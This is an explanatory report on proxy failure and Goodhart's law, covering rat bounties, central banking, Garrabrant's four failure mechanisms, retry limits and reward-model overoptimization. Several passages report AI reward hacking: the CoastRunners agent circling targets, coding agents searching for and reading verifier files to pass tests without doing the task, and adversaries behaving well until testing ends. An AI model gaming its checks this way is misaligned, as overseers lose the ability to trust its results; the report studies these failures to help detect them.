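# How proxy criteria fail, and how near-miss cases show what they leave out

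## Criteria, proxies and the two ways a test can be wrong

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot easily observe. Exam marks stand in for what a pupil has learned, and software tests for whether a program is correct. Proxies are useful because they mostly agree with what they stand for. They tend to fail when people start to use them to choose, reward or train, because cases then turn up that score well but are not what anyone wanted. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writers have described it in monetary policy, policing and university audits, and AI researchers encounter it when they train systems on a score.

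In this report, the property is what someone actually wants of a case, such as that a program is correct or that an AI system accepts shutdown. The criterion is the stated condition or measurement people use to accept, reward or rank cases, such as an exam, a definition, a marking rubric or the reward signal of a learning program. A criterion is a proxy to the extent that it agrees with the property only in part, as is normal. A verifier is a program or model that applies a criterion automatically and returns a pass, a fail or a score.

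People lose this distinction in practice, even though it sounds obvious. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes managers who forget that their measures are imperfect and start treating them as identical to their goals. Management researchers call this habit strategy surrogation.

### The four outcomes

A case can pass or fail a criterion, and it can have or lack the property the criterion is meant to detect. A bounty on rats illustrates all four combinations. In 1902, as John, Caldwell and colleagues recount in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), French colonial officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and paid rat catchers for every corpse. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay for tails instead, offering every resident one cent a tail. The property they wanted was a rat's removal from the city's population,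 and the criterion they used was a tail.

| | Has the property: the city has one rat fewer | Lacks the property: the city has no fewer rats |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes: someone hands in a tail** | Correct pass: a catcher kills a wild rat and delivers its tail | False pass: the tail comes from a rat let go alive, or from one bred for the bounty |
| **Fails: nobody hands in a tail** | False fail: a catcher kills a wild rat and loses the tail in the sewer | Correct fail: the rat is alive and has its tail |

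A false pass, which some writers call a "false positive" or "unearned pass", satisfies the criterion but lacks the property. A false fail has the property but doesn't satisfy the criterion. In Hanoi, the harm came from false passes. Tailless rats were soon running through the city, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the programme ended, people released the now worthless rats and the population surged. Paying for tails instead of corpses had dropped a condition that nobody had written down, which was that the rat be dead. Even the corpse bounty was flawed, since deliveries had climbed for months with no apparent effect on the rats underground.

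People who apply a criterion tend to hear about its false fails but have to look for its false passes. A catcher who kills a rat and gets no money will complain, but one who gets a cent for the tail of a farmed rat will not.

Anyone who relies on the passing cases needs to know the false-pass share, the fraction of passing cases that are false passes. It depends on the proportion of tested cases that should pass, as well as on the criterion. Suppose a test suite passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones. If 800 of 1,000 submitted programs are correct, 760 correct programs and 20 incorrect ones pass, so the false-pass share is 20 in 780, or about 2.6%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, the same suite, with the same error rates, passes 95 correct programs and 90 incorrect ones, so the share is 90 in 185, or nearly 49%.

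### Near misses and near passes

A near miss is a case that lacks the property but differs in one respect from a case that has it. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used the term in his work on how programs learn concepts from examples. A near pass is a case that fails just one condition of the criterion. Because the criterion is only a proxy, a case can be close to having the property without being close to meeting the criterion, and vice versa.

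For example, an assistant in a shop that copies door keys checks each copy. The property is that the copy opens the door. The assistant's criterion has three conditions: the blank is the right type, the copy's outline matches the original's when the assistant holds the two together, and the blank carries the lock maker's stamp.

Suppose one notch of a copied key is a fraction of a millimetre too shallow, so the key will not turn. It is a near miss because it is one notch away from working. The error is too small to see, so the key meets all three conditions, which makes it a false pass and not a near pass. Now suppose the notches are perfect but the blank has no stamp. This key opens the door and fails only on the stamp, so it is a near pass and a false fail. It cannot be a near miss, because it has the property. A key with one visibly wrong notch is both a near miss and a near pass, and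 the assistant is right to throw it away.

Confusing the two sends people to look in the wrong place. Someone who looks for faults among the near passes will search the reject bin and miss the key with the shallow notch, which has already been sold. The repairs also differ. Catching the shallow notch requires an extra condition, such as trying the key in the lock, while the unstamped key suggests that the assistant could drop a condition. Software testers often make their own near misses, called mutants, by introducing one small deliberate change into a copy of a correct program. They then run the test suite on the mutant to see whether any test fails.

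### Selection

Selection is any process that favours cases scoring higher on the criterion, such as picking the best of many, retrying until something passes, or training a system on its score. It makes false passes more common than chance alone would, even if no one intends this, because it favours anything that scores well, whether or not it has the property.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets credit from a verifier or reward without accomplishing the intended task. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, using the game's score as a proxy for racing well. Players scored points by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one place and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared, and it did not finish the race.

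### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's remark came out of the failure of one of his own equations. Around 1970 he worked at the Bank of England, which, as he recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997), asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable, meaning whether an equation could calculate from national income and interest rates how much money people and firms would want to hold. His estimates looked quite stable. A later Bank paper, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes a colleague's conclusion that such equations explained the past well enough to be a useful guide for monetary policy. The Bank used Goodhart's work as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending, because if the equation was stable, interest rates alone could control the quantity of money.

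The Bank introduced its new policy in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the change of regime, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back.

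Goodhart was intrigued by a pattern across countries. Between 1972 and 1974 these equations performed badly in most developed economies, but the one that broke down worst was almost always for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In Britain the equation for narrow money, which the Bank of England had not preferred, kept working. Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a jocular footnote at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

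That is a much narrower statement than the one in use today. It concerns an authority that tries to use a correlation between measured quantities, such as money and national income, for control. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart's term for that authority is "a government". The statement includes nothing about tests, rewards or measures that stand in for a hard-to-observe quality, and it does not require anyone to cheat.

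The evidence behind the remark was also modest. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes it as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. An oil shock and a property boom and bust in the same years would have strained the equations anyway, but they don't explain why the chosen indicators did worst. Luck may be part of the explanation. According to the same account, each country tended to choose the definition of money that had shown the most stable relationship so far. A relationship chosen for having the best record is likely to be less stable than that record suggests.

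Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had reached a related conclusion about social statistics, and Manheim thinks he did so first. According to Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more it will distort the social process it is meant to monitor.

Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, were one of Campbell's examples of both halves of his law. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could delay recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupts the number. Prosecutors could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some he probably had not committed, which corrupts the justice process as well. Campbell took this evidence seriously but conceded that most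 of it was anecdotal.

Campbell found a clearer case in a school experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors there were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to questions from the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test, which amounted to denying that any property existed apart from the criterion. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value once the scores become the aim.

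Manheim distinguishes Campbell's concern with participants who exploit a metric from Goodhart's observation that conclusions drawn from a system's past behaviour stop holding when the rules change. Those conclusions can fail even when nobody exploits the metric.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, and refines the wording in Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes a poorer guide to individual performance the more everyone expects students to get one. Her version leaves out Goodhart's references to government and to a statistical regularity,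 so it covers any measure that anyone adopts as a target. That breadth has made it useful well outside economics but also hard to test, because the sentence does not specify how much worse the measure becomes, or under how much pressure.

### One mechanism or several

John and colleagues collect about two dozen versions of the pattern, among them Campbell's law, the body counts of the Vietnam War, peacocks' tails and addiction, and propose that a single mechanism, "proxy failure", underlies them all. In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. This creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal, and the two diverge unless something in the system counteracts that pressure. The regulator can be a government or a population of peahens choosing mates, and neither the regulator nor the agents need intentions or awareness. John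 and colleagues use "failure" to mean divergence, which is often only partial.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with commentaries from many disciplines. In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) say that the commentaries confirmed the main proposition, though this is their own reading of their critics. The proposition is easiest to accept when stated as generally as they state it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish at least four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal, and a repair for one may do nothing about another. The shared description is reason enough to take a warning from central banking seriously in AI training, but it is not detailed enough to guide the choice of repair.

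### What to ask of a criterion

Five questions help in deciding whether to trust a criterion, and taking them in order saves effort. The first is how a case could meet the criterion without having the property, or the reverse. It comes first because such cases are hard to search for until someone has described them. The second is how strongly people or training processes will select on the criterion. An exam that works well enough to place thirty pupils in sets may be a poor way to find the best candidate among ten thousand.

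Someone who suspects a gap and has some idea of the pressure can work out which cases would show the gap, then find or build them, such as a key with one shallow notch or a live rat without a tail. The next step is to count how many passes are currently false among the cases that people actually submit. If there are too many, somebody will change the criterion, and then the change has to be tested to see whether it holds. The new condition is also a proxy and needs the same scrutiny as the old one, as with Hanoi's tail bounty, which was itself a revision of an earlier rule.

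## Four ways a criterion comes apart from the property

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested in 2017 that a proxy can fail through at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He and Manheim worked them out more formally in a paper the following year. *New paper*, the MIRI blog post announcing it, illustrates all four with height and basketball.

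Garrabrant writes V for a case's true value (how much of the property it has) and U for its score on the criterion. In the simplest setup, whoever applies the criterion cannot observe V, so they accept every case whose U reaches some threshold.

### Regressional: the score includes luck

Suppose each score U is the true value V plus an error X. A case with a very high score probably has both a high value and a positive error, since each raises the score, so its value will tend to fall short of its score. Height helps in basketball, but as MIRI points out, the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.

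A short calculation gives the size of the shortfall. Let V and X be independent normal variables with mean zero, and look for a number b that leaves V − bU uncorrelated with U. Because V and X are independent,

Cov(V − bU, U) = Var(V) − b·(Var(V) + Var(X)),

which is zero when b = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). V and U are jointly normal, and for jointly normal variables zero correlation means independence. Knowing that U = u therefore gives no information about V − bU, whose mean stays at zero. The mean of V must then be bu:

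E[V | U = u] = u·Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the value and the error have equal variances, b is 0.5. A case that scores 4 then has an expected value of 2, and the other 2 points are error. If the error's variance is a quarter of the value's variance, b is 0.8 and the same score predicts a value of 3.2.

The expected value is the same fraction of the score at every level. When the variances are equal, a case that scores 1 has an expected value of 0.5. Selection makes the gap between the two more noticeable because it picks out high scores, where the gap is widest. Under a normal distribution, a higher score still predicts a higher value, so the top scorer remains the best choice. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with heavy-tailed errors, value can fall as scores rise among the top scorers.

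Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) brought to their field's attention. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's illustration, in which someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation one. But the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

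Measuring the highest-scoring cases again, with an error independent of the first, reveals a regressional failure. In the example with equal variances, cases that first scored 4 will average 2 the second time.

### Extremal: selection reaches unfamiliar cases

People usually trust a criterion because they have checked it on ordinary cases, but strong selection can turn up cases far outside that range, where the relationship they observed no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, would have struggled to play at all. He grew to 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Measurement error doesn't explain this failure, since he really was that tall.

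Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal failure. In one, which they call model insufficiency, a single relationship holds throughout, but people have learned a simplified version of it. Suppose the value of a case with score u is really u − u²/20. For scores between 0 and 2, the second term never exceeds 0.2, so anyone with slightly noisy data would fit a straight line. But the value peaks at 5 when the score is 10, and falls to zero when the score is 20.

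The other form is a change of regime, in which the relationship changes beyond some point. In the paper's model, the value is U + x up to a threshold and U + y above it. A wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance would be an example. Someone who has learned how much damage to expect from each reading would underestimate the damage in the strongest storms.

An extremal failure persists when the cases are measured again. It can be recognized because the best-scoring cases look unlike anything in the data used to check the criterion. One example is edge instantiation, where a system meets a stated goal in an extreme and unintended way. Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that weak selection may give no warning before strong selection reaches a region where cases behave very differently.

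### Causal: raising the score leaves the property where it was

A score and a property can be correlated because the property causes the score, or because something else causes both. In either case, raising the score by another route will not raise the property. In MIRI's example, which reverses the basketball case, a person who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall and takes up basketball. In Demski and Garrabrant's even simpler example, someone tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella.

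Looking for days when many people carry umbrellas is a good way to find rain, but handing out umbrellas won't cause any. If a criterion similarly works for choosing among existing cases but stops working when people try to raise scores, the failure is causal.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where an intervention can break the link between a property and the score used to measure it. An intervention can act on the score itself, as when a teacher changes the grades so that they no longer reflect what pupils have learned. It can also act on an intermediate step between the property and the score, or on a shared cause. For example, pupils' results on two tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, results on one test will predict results on the other less well, although the pupils may be no worse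 off.

A criterion can fail in this way even when the person using it understands the causes. Someone may know exactly how wind speed varies across a plain and build windmills where it is highest, but the windmills will then slow the wind.

In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good example from AI, but coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, now provide some. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model to spot reward hacking in records of such agents at work. A version given only the agents' commands and terminal output was best at spotting hacks that involved inspecting the verifier, for example by searching for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. An agent that finds out what the verifier expects can produce it without doing the task, which raises the score and leaves the property unchanged. Experimenters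 had told the agents in these records to hack, so the records show how such hacks work but not how often agents attempt them unprompted.

### Adversarial: someone else wants the pass

The fourth mechanism requires another agent with its own goal, which Garrabrant calls W. If that agent knows that people select on U, it has a reason to make high U scores coincide with W, and high scores then stop coinciding with V. For instance, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height.

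Manheim and Garrabrant model how an agent can exploit a selection it does not control. The regulator, who applies the criterion, selects for high U = V + X, where V is the property and X is the error. The agent wants high W and acts first, favouring cases in which the product W·X is large. Both W and X vary around zero, so the product is large when both are strongly positive or both strongly negative, and the agent has not yet gained anything on average. The regulator then selects the high scores, which discards most of the cases with negative errors and leaves largely those in which W is high.

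In other cases the regulator creates the agent's motive by paying for high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The agent finds a cause of high scores that had never varied before and starts to vary it. Hanoi's rat farms are a good example. Until officials paid for tails, people had little reason to breed rats in the city, so a tail would have been fair evidence of a wild rat.

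An agent can exploit a criterion without breaking any rule. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes electricity markets that set prices with a known optimisation procedure. Owners of power plants or power lines can schedule maintenance so that the procedure produces prices that benefit them, as Enron legally did.

The sign of this failure is that false passes tend to come from people who gain by passing, and to increase once those people learn the criterion. A small trial may miss them entirely because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an adversary has reason to behave well until testing is over. They add that the adversary need not come from outside, since a search through a large enough space of possible programs is bound to include some that use adversarial strategies.

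They also suggest a rough order in which the failures appear as selection gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and finally adversarial. If so, correcting for luck in the scores deals only with the regressional failure, which appears first.

### The dispute over the categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional failure is not what Goodhart was talking about. Suppose taller players are better on average all the way up. A coach who picks by height alone won't get the best player, but height is as good a guide among the tallest players as among shorter ones. The case therefore fits neither Goodhart's wording, which requires a regularity to collapse, nor Strathern's, which requires a measure to stop being a good one.

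The critic considered two broader definitions of Goodhart's law. Under the first, the law is that attempts to optimise something through an imperfect proxy often fail, which includes regressional failure. The second, which the critic preferred, excludes regressional failure because it counts only failure beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

The regression formula supports the critic, because b is the same at every score and so the relationship between U and V stays intact. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and their regressional model does not produce one. They concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, and explain that nobody had laid those terms out formally. The critic also allowed that people may underestimate how far even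 closely correlated measures separate at the top, which is a decent reason to keep the category, whether or not it should carry Goodhart's name.

The meaning of "regressional Goodhart" has since shifted. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper about AI systems that promise to follow instructions on how to do a task and then don't, classes one of its theorems as regressional Goodhart and describes this as a correlation that "breaks at the optimum". In Garrabrant's regressional model, the correlation never breaks. It helps to check which model a writer means, because a discount that corrects for luck will not fix a broken correlation.

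The same critic thought "adversarial" was extremely broad compared with the other categories, and proposed some ways to divide it. One was to separate incentives whose highest point is in the wrong place from those that only push the wrong way locally. In one local case, an agent learning to navigate a room could end the episode by walking out of bounds. Rewards were hard to reach and penalties were common, so it learned to leave at once with a score of zero.

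Manheim replied under the post that he and Garrabrant had already said this category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He pointed to his paper *Multiparty Dynamics*, which divides failures among several agents into five kinds. Two, accidental steering and coordination failure, can occur without a hostile party. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions can each take a catch that looks harmless but together collapse the fish population. The other three involve an opponent, who may exploit gaps in the victim's model of the situation, supply false or filtered evidence, or tamper directly with the victim's reward or data.

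In the reply, he mainly argued that every failure among several agents is also a failure that a single agent could suffer, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This is a good answer, but it changes what the category means. "Adversarial" then refers to who caused a failure, while the other three labels describe how the score and the property came to differ. A false pass can easily be both adversarial and causal. Manheim and Garrabrant count it as causal when a teacher who sets the criterion alters the grades, but treat it as a different case when a teacher alters them to satisfy someone else's criterion.

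Other boundaries between the types are just as unclear. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes power as hard to classify because people who gain it find that others agree with them more. That looks adversarial if the others are deceiving them on purpose, and closer to regressional if they merely defer. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, is extremal, causal or a fifth type. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating the cases but not with fully formalising the problem. The four labels are more useful for finding false passes than for classifying them.

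### Which failures a near miss can expose

A near miss differs in one respect from a case that has the property. If the near miss passes the criterion, the criterion must be leaving out a condition about that respect. Near misses are therefore useful for diagnosing failures caused by an omitted condition, which is usually the cause of extremal, causal and adversarial failures. Typically the condition held in every case people had looked at, so nobody thought to write it down.

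A criterion can omit a condition that ordinary cases already meet. A coach who recruits on height has no rule about being able to run, because almost everyone of ordinary height can. The near miss is a very tall player who has every skill but cannot feel his feet. For the coding agent, the near miss is a program that copies the right answers from the verifier's files instead of working them out. The omitted condition concerns where the answers came from, so someone who inspects only the output cannot tell this program from one that did the work. Similarly, the officials in Hanoi had no condition about where a rat was born, and a farmed rat's tail looks the same as a wild rat's.

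The match is not perfect. A value that follows a curve such as u − u²/20 declines gradually, so there may be no single condition that separates good cases from bad. An adversary can also exploit luck, for instance by resubmitting an essay until a careless marker passes it, and the essay that passes is then identical to the ones that failed.

A near miss that scores well purely by luck doesn't show what the criterion leaves out. Suppose two cases both score 4, but one has a value of 4 and no error, while the other has a value of 0 and an error of 4. They will differ in many ways, but if the error is random, none of those differences explains it. Adding a condition based on one of these differences would fit the criterion to chance and would not exclude the next lucky case.

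Discounting the score or measuring again helps with luck. Smith and Winkler recommend treating value estimates as noisy and combining them with prior estimates, which is what the regression formula does when the prior estimate is zero. A discount lowers expectations without changing the ranking if all the scores are equally noisy, but it can change the ranking if some are noisier than others. For example, a score of 4 with b at 0.5 is discounted to 2, while a more reliable score of 3 with b at 0.8 is discounted to 2.4 and should rank higher.

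Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme example, in which the value has variance 1 and the error is +10 or −10 with equal odds. A score of 10.5 then almost certainly means a value of 0.5, and a score of −9.2 almost certainly means a value of 0.8, so the case with the far lower score is better. They also warn that such calculations are often too hard to carry out, and can be trusted only if their assumptions allow for how the world actually is.

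Repeated measurement reduces the error. Averaging n scores with independent errors divides the error variance by n. If the true value and the error of a single score have equal variances, one score of 4 predicts a value of 2, but four scores that average 4 predict 3.2.

An omitted condition is easy to mistake for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant note that if a criterion ignores a factor that varies the way people expect errors to vary, the factor just adds noise. Suppose a marker never checks quotations and so gives undeserved marks to pupils who invent them. Across a class, those marks look like ordinary marking error, and averaging the same marker's grades will not remove them. But if the marker grades the essays again from scratch, random slips will mostly change while the marks for invented quotations stay. An excess that persists like this is worth investigating with a near miss, such as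 a sound essay with one genuine quotation replaced by a fabricated one.

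## How much selection a criterion can bear

A criterion that works under weak selection may fail under strong selection. For a criterion that only passes or fails cases, we can use simple arithmetic to find when passes stop being trustworthy. The limit is harder to find for a graded score, because it depends on how the score behaves in cases nobody has looked at yet.

### Pass or fail

Suppose that a share p of attempts has the property and that all of these pass. Of the remaining attempts, a share f passes too. Out of all attempts, p are then correct passes and (1 − p)f are false passes, so

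false-pass share = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

When a criterion passes every attempt that has the property and a fraction f of those that lack it, the share of passes that are false depends on how common the property is. With f at 0.1, if half the attempts have the property, 0.05/0.55, or 9%, of passes are false. If only one attempt in twenty has it, the share is 0.095/0.145, or 66%. Most passes are genuine only if f is smaller than p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that have the property. If only one attempt in a thousand has it, the criterion therefore has to reject more than 99.9% of the others for most passes to be genuine.

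Retrying until something passes makes a pass more likely but doesn't change the share of passes that are false, as long as the attempts are independent and p and f stay fixed. Let q = p + (1 − p)f be the chance that a single attempt passes. The probability that the first pass comes at attempt k and is false is (1 − q)^(k−1)·(1 − p)f. Summing this over all k gives (1 − p)f/q, the formula above.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, applied this to AI models that write code. A weak model that writes programs until one passes a set of tests cannot match a strong model, however many attempts it gets, if the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's passing programs. Some researchers had hoped that enough attempts would close the gap, but this limit disappears only if the tests never pass a wrong program.

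They tested the idea on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests decided whether a program was correct. On a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, one program also cut each number down to a whole number, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models had higher false-pass shares, and many could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, even with unlimited retries.

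Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. The formula offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. A weaker model has a lower p, which raises the false-pass share even if f is the same for every model.

In practice, retrying does raise the share of passes that are false, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Easy tasks mostly pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mainly from hard tasks, where p is low. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, Stroebl and colleagues estimate that 58% of HumanEval tasks are easy, with an average p of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with an average p of 0.13. They estimate f at 0.25. By the formula, about 4% of passes on easy tasks are false, compared with 63% on hard ones. The table shows the combined share as the model gets more attempts at each task.

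| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct pass | Tasks with a false pass | Tasks with no pass | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 21% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 24% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 28% |

Of the passes that come only on the third attempt, 58% are false. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct pass does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average, so it is better to stop after two. Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits when they replayed their models' actual answers. When they assumed that a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct pass does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they did not count computing time against further attempts.

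All of this assumes that the model doesn't learn from failed attempts. During training it does, and it may learn to write wrong answers that pass. Unlike retrying alone, training can therefore raise f.

### Curves for graded scores

Developers often train language models on a graded score. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then favour answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answer quality changes as this selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, to label which answers were better. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

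They compared two kinds of selection. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that its answers score higher.

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the average, over the answers produced after selection, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each answer. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence.

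For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and since E[log u] is −1/n after selection,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance grows very slowly. It is 1.18 for the best of 10 answers and only 2.43 for the best of 1,000.

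Gao and colleagues set the average gold score before selection to zero. As d increased, the gold score R rose and then fell, roughly along these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much selection helps at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Both have to come from data, and separately for each method. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

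d = α/(2β).

The gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The next table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, for best-of-n sampling.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
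| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and going somewhat past the peak loses little of it. The peak is also very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.125 moves the peak from 147 answers to about 24 million, which few people would generate. A moderate improvement in a proxy can therefore be enough to avoid the decline in practice, at least for this kind of selection.

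Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the gold score for samples of up to 60,000, which is a good test of the curve. They also found that β fell steadily as the proxy reward models got larger. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

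Distances are not comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger d both to improve the answers and to make them worse, partly because training can change a model in ways that affect neither score. A distance that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed to be safe for the other.

Independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced the decline, because under the regression formula a higher score always predicts a higher value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal failure. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and selection then picks answers so long that this stops being true.

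These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but at least one of the curves has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The decline therefore occurred even without a separate reward model. Adjusting the training to discourage long answers didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

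In both studies, however, a model judged the answers in place of people (the gold model in one, GPT-4 in the other). Neither study measures how far that model's judgement differs from what people want, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. They also warned that the curves might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which theirs could not. Coding agents that search for a verifier's files can already do something close to this, so a smooth curve fitted to earlier models may not describe these agents well.

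### Proxies that nobody could exploit

A more ambitious aim is to find a proxy that is safe under any amount of selection. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigated when this is possible. A policy is a rule for how a system acts in each situation. They call a proxy hackable if some policy gets a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. Otherwise, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

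One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more points than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom, it never ranks a cleaning plan above one that is worth more, even though the kitchen still earns nothing.

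That second proxy is safe only if the robot's choices are never random. If it can act at random, one policy can earn more points than another but be worth less. For example, always cleaning just the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9, and otherwise doing nothing, on average earns 0.9 points and is worth 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. A policy's reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If policies can vary freely, and the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small change in policy will increase one and decrease the other. So a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or ranks them all equally, which makes it useless.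 Looking only at policies with nearly the best proxy reward doesn't help, because these can still vary slightly in every direction.

If the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. Restricting what a system can do may therefore make a hackable proxy safe.

The theorem is only limited cause for alarm. Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so the label does not separate good proxies from bad ones. It takes no account of how much true reward is at stake or how likely training is to find the troublesome policies. A proxy also counts as hackable if some very good behaviour happens to score badly. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this hardly matters when the behaviour is very unlikely to arise, as with a robot solving climate change while learning to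 wash dishes.

### What happens to attributes the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more. In their model, people want more of each of the world's several attributes, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy rewards only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and score higher.

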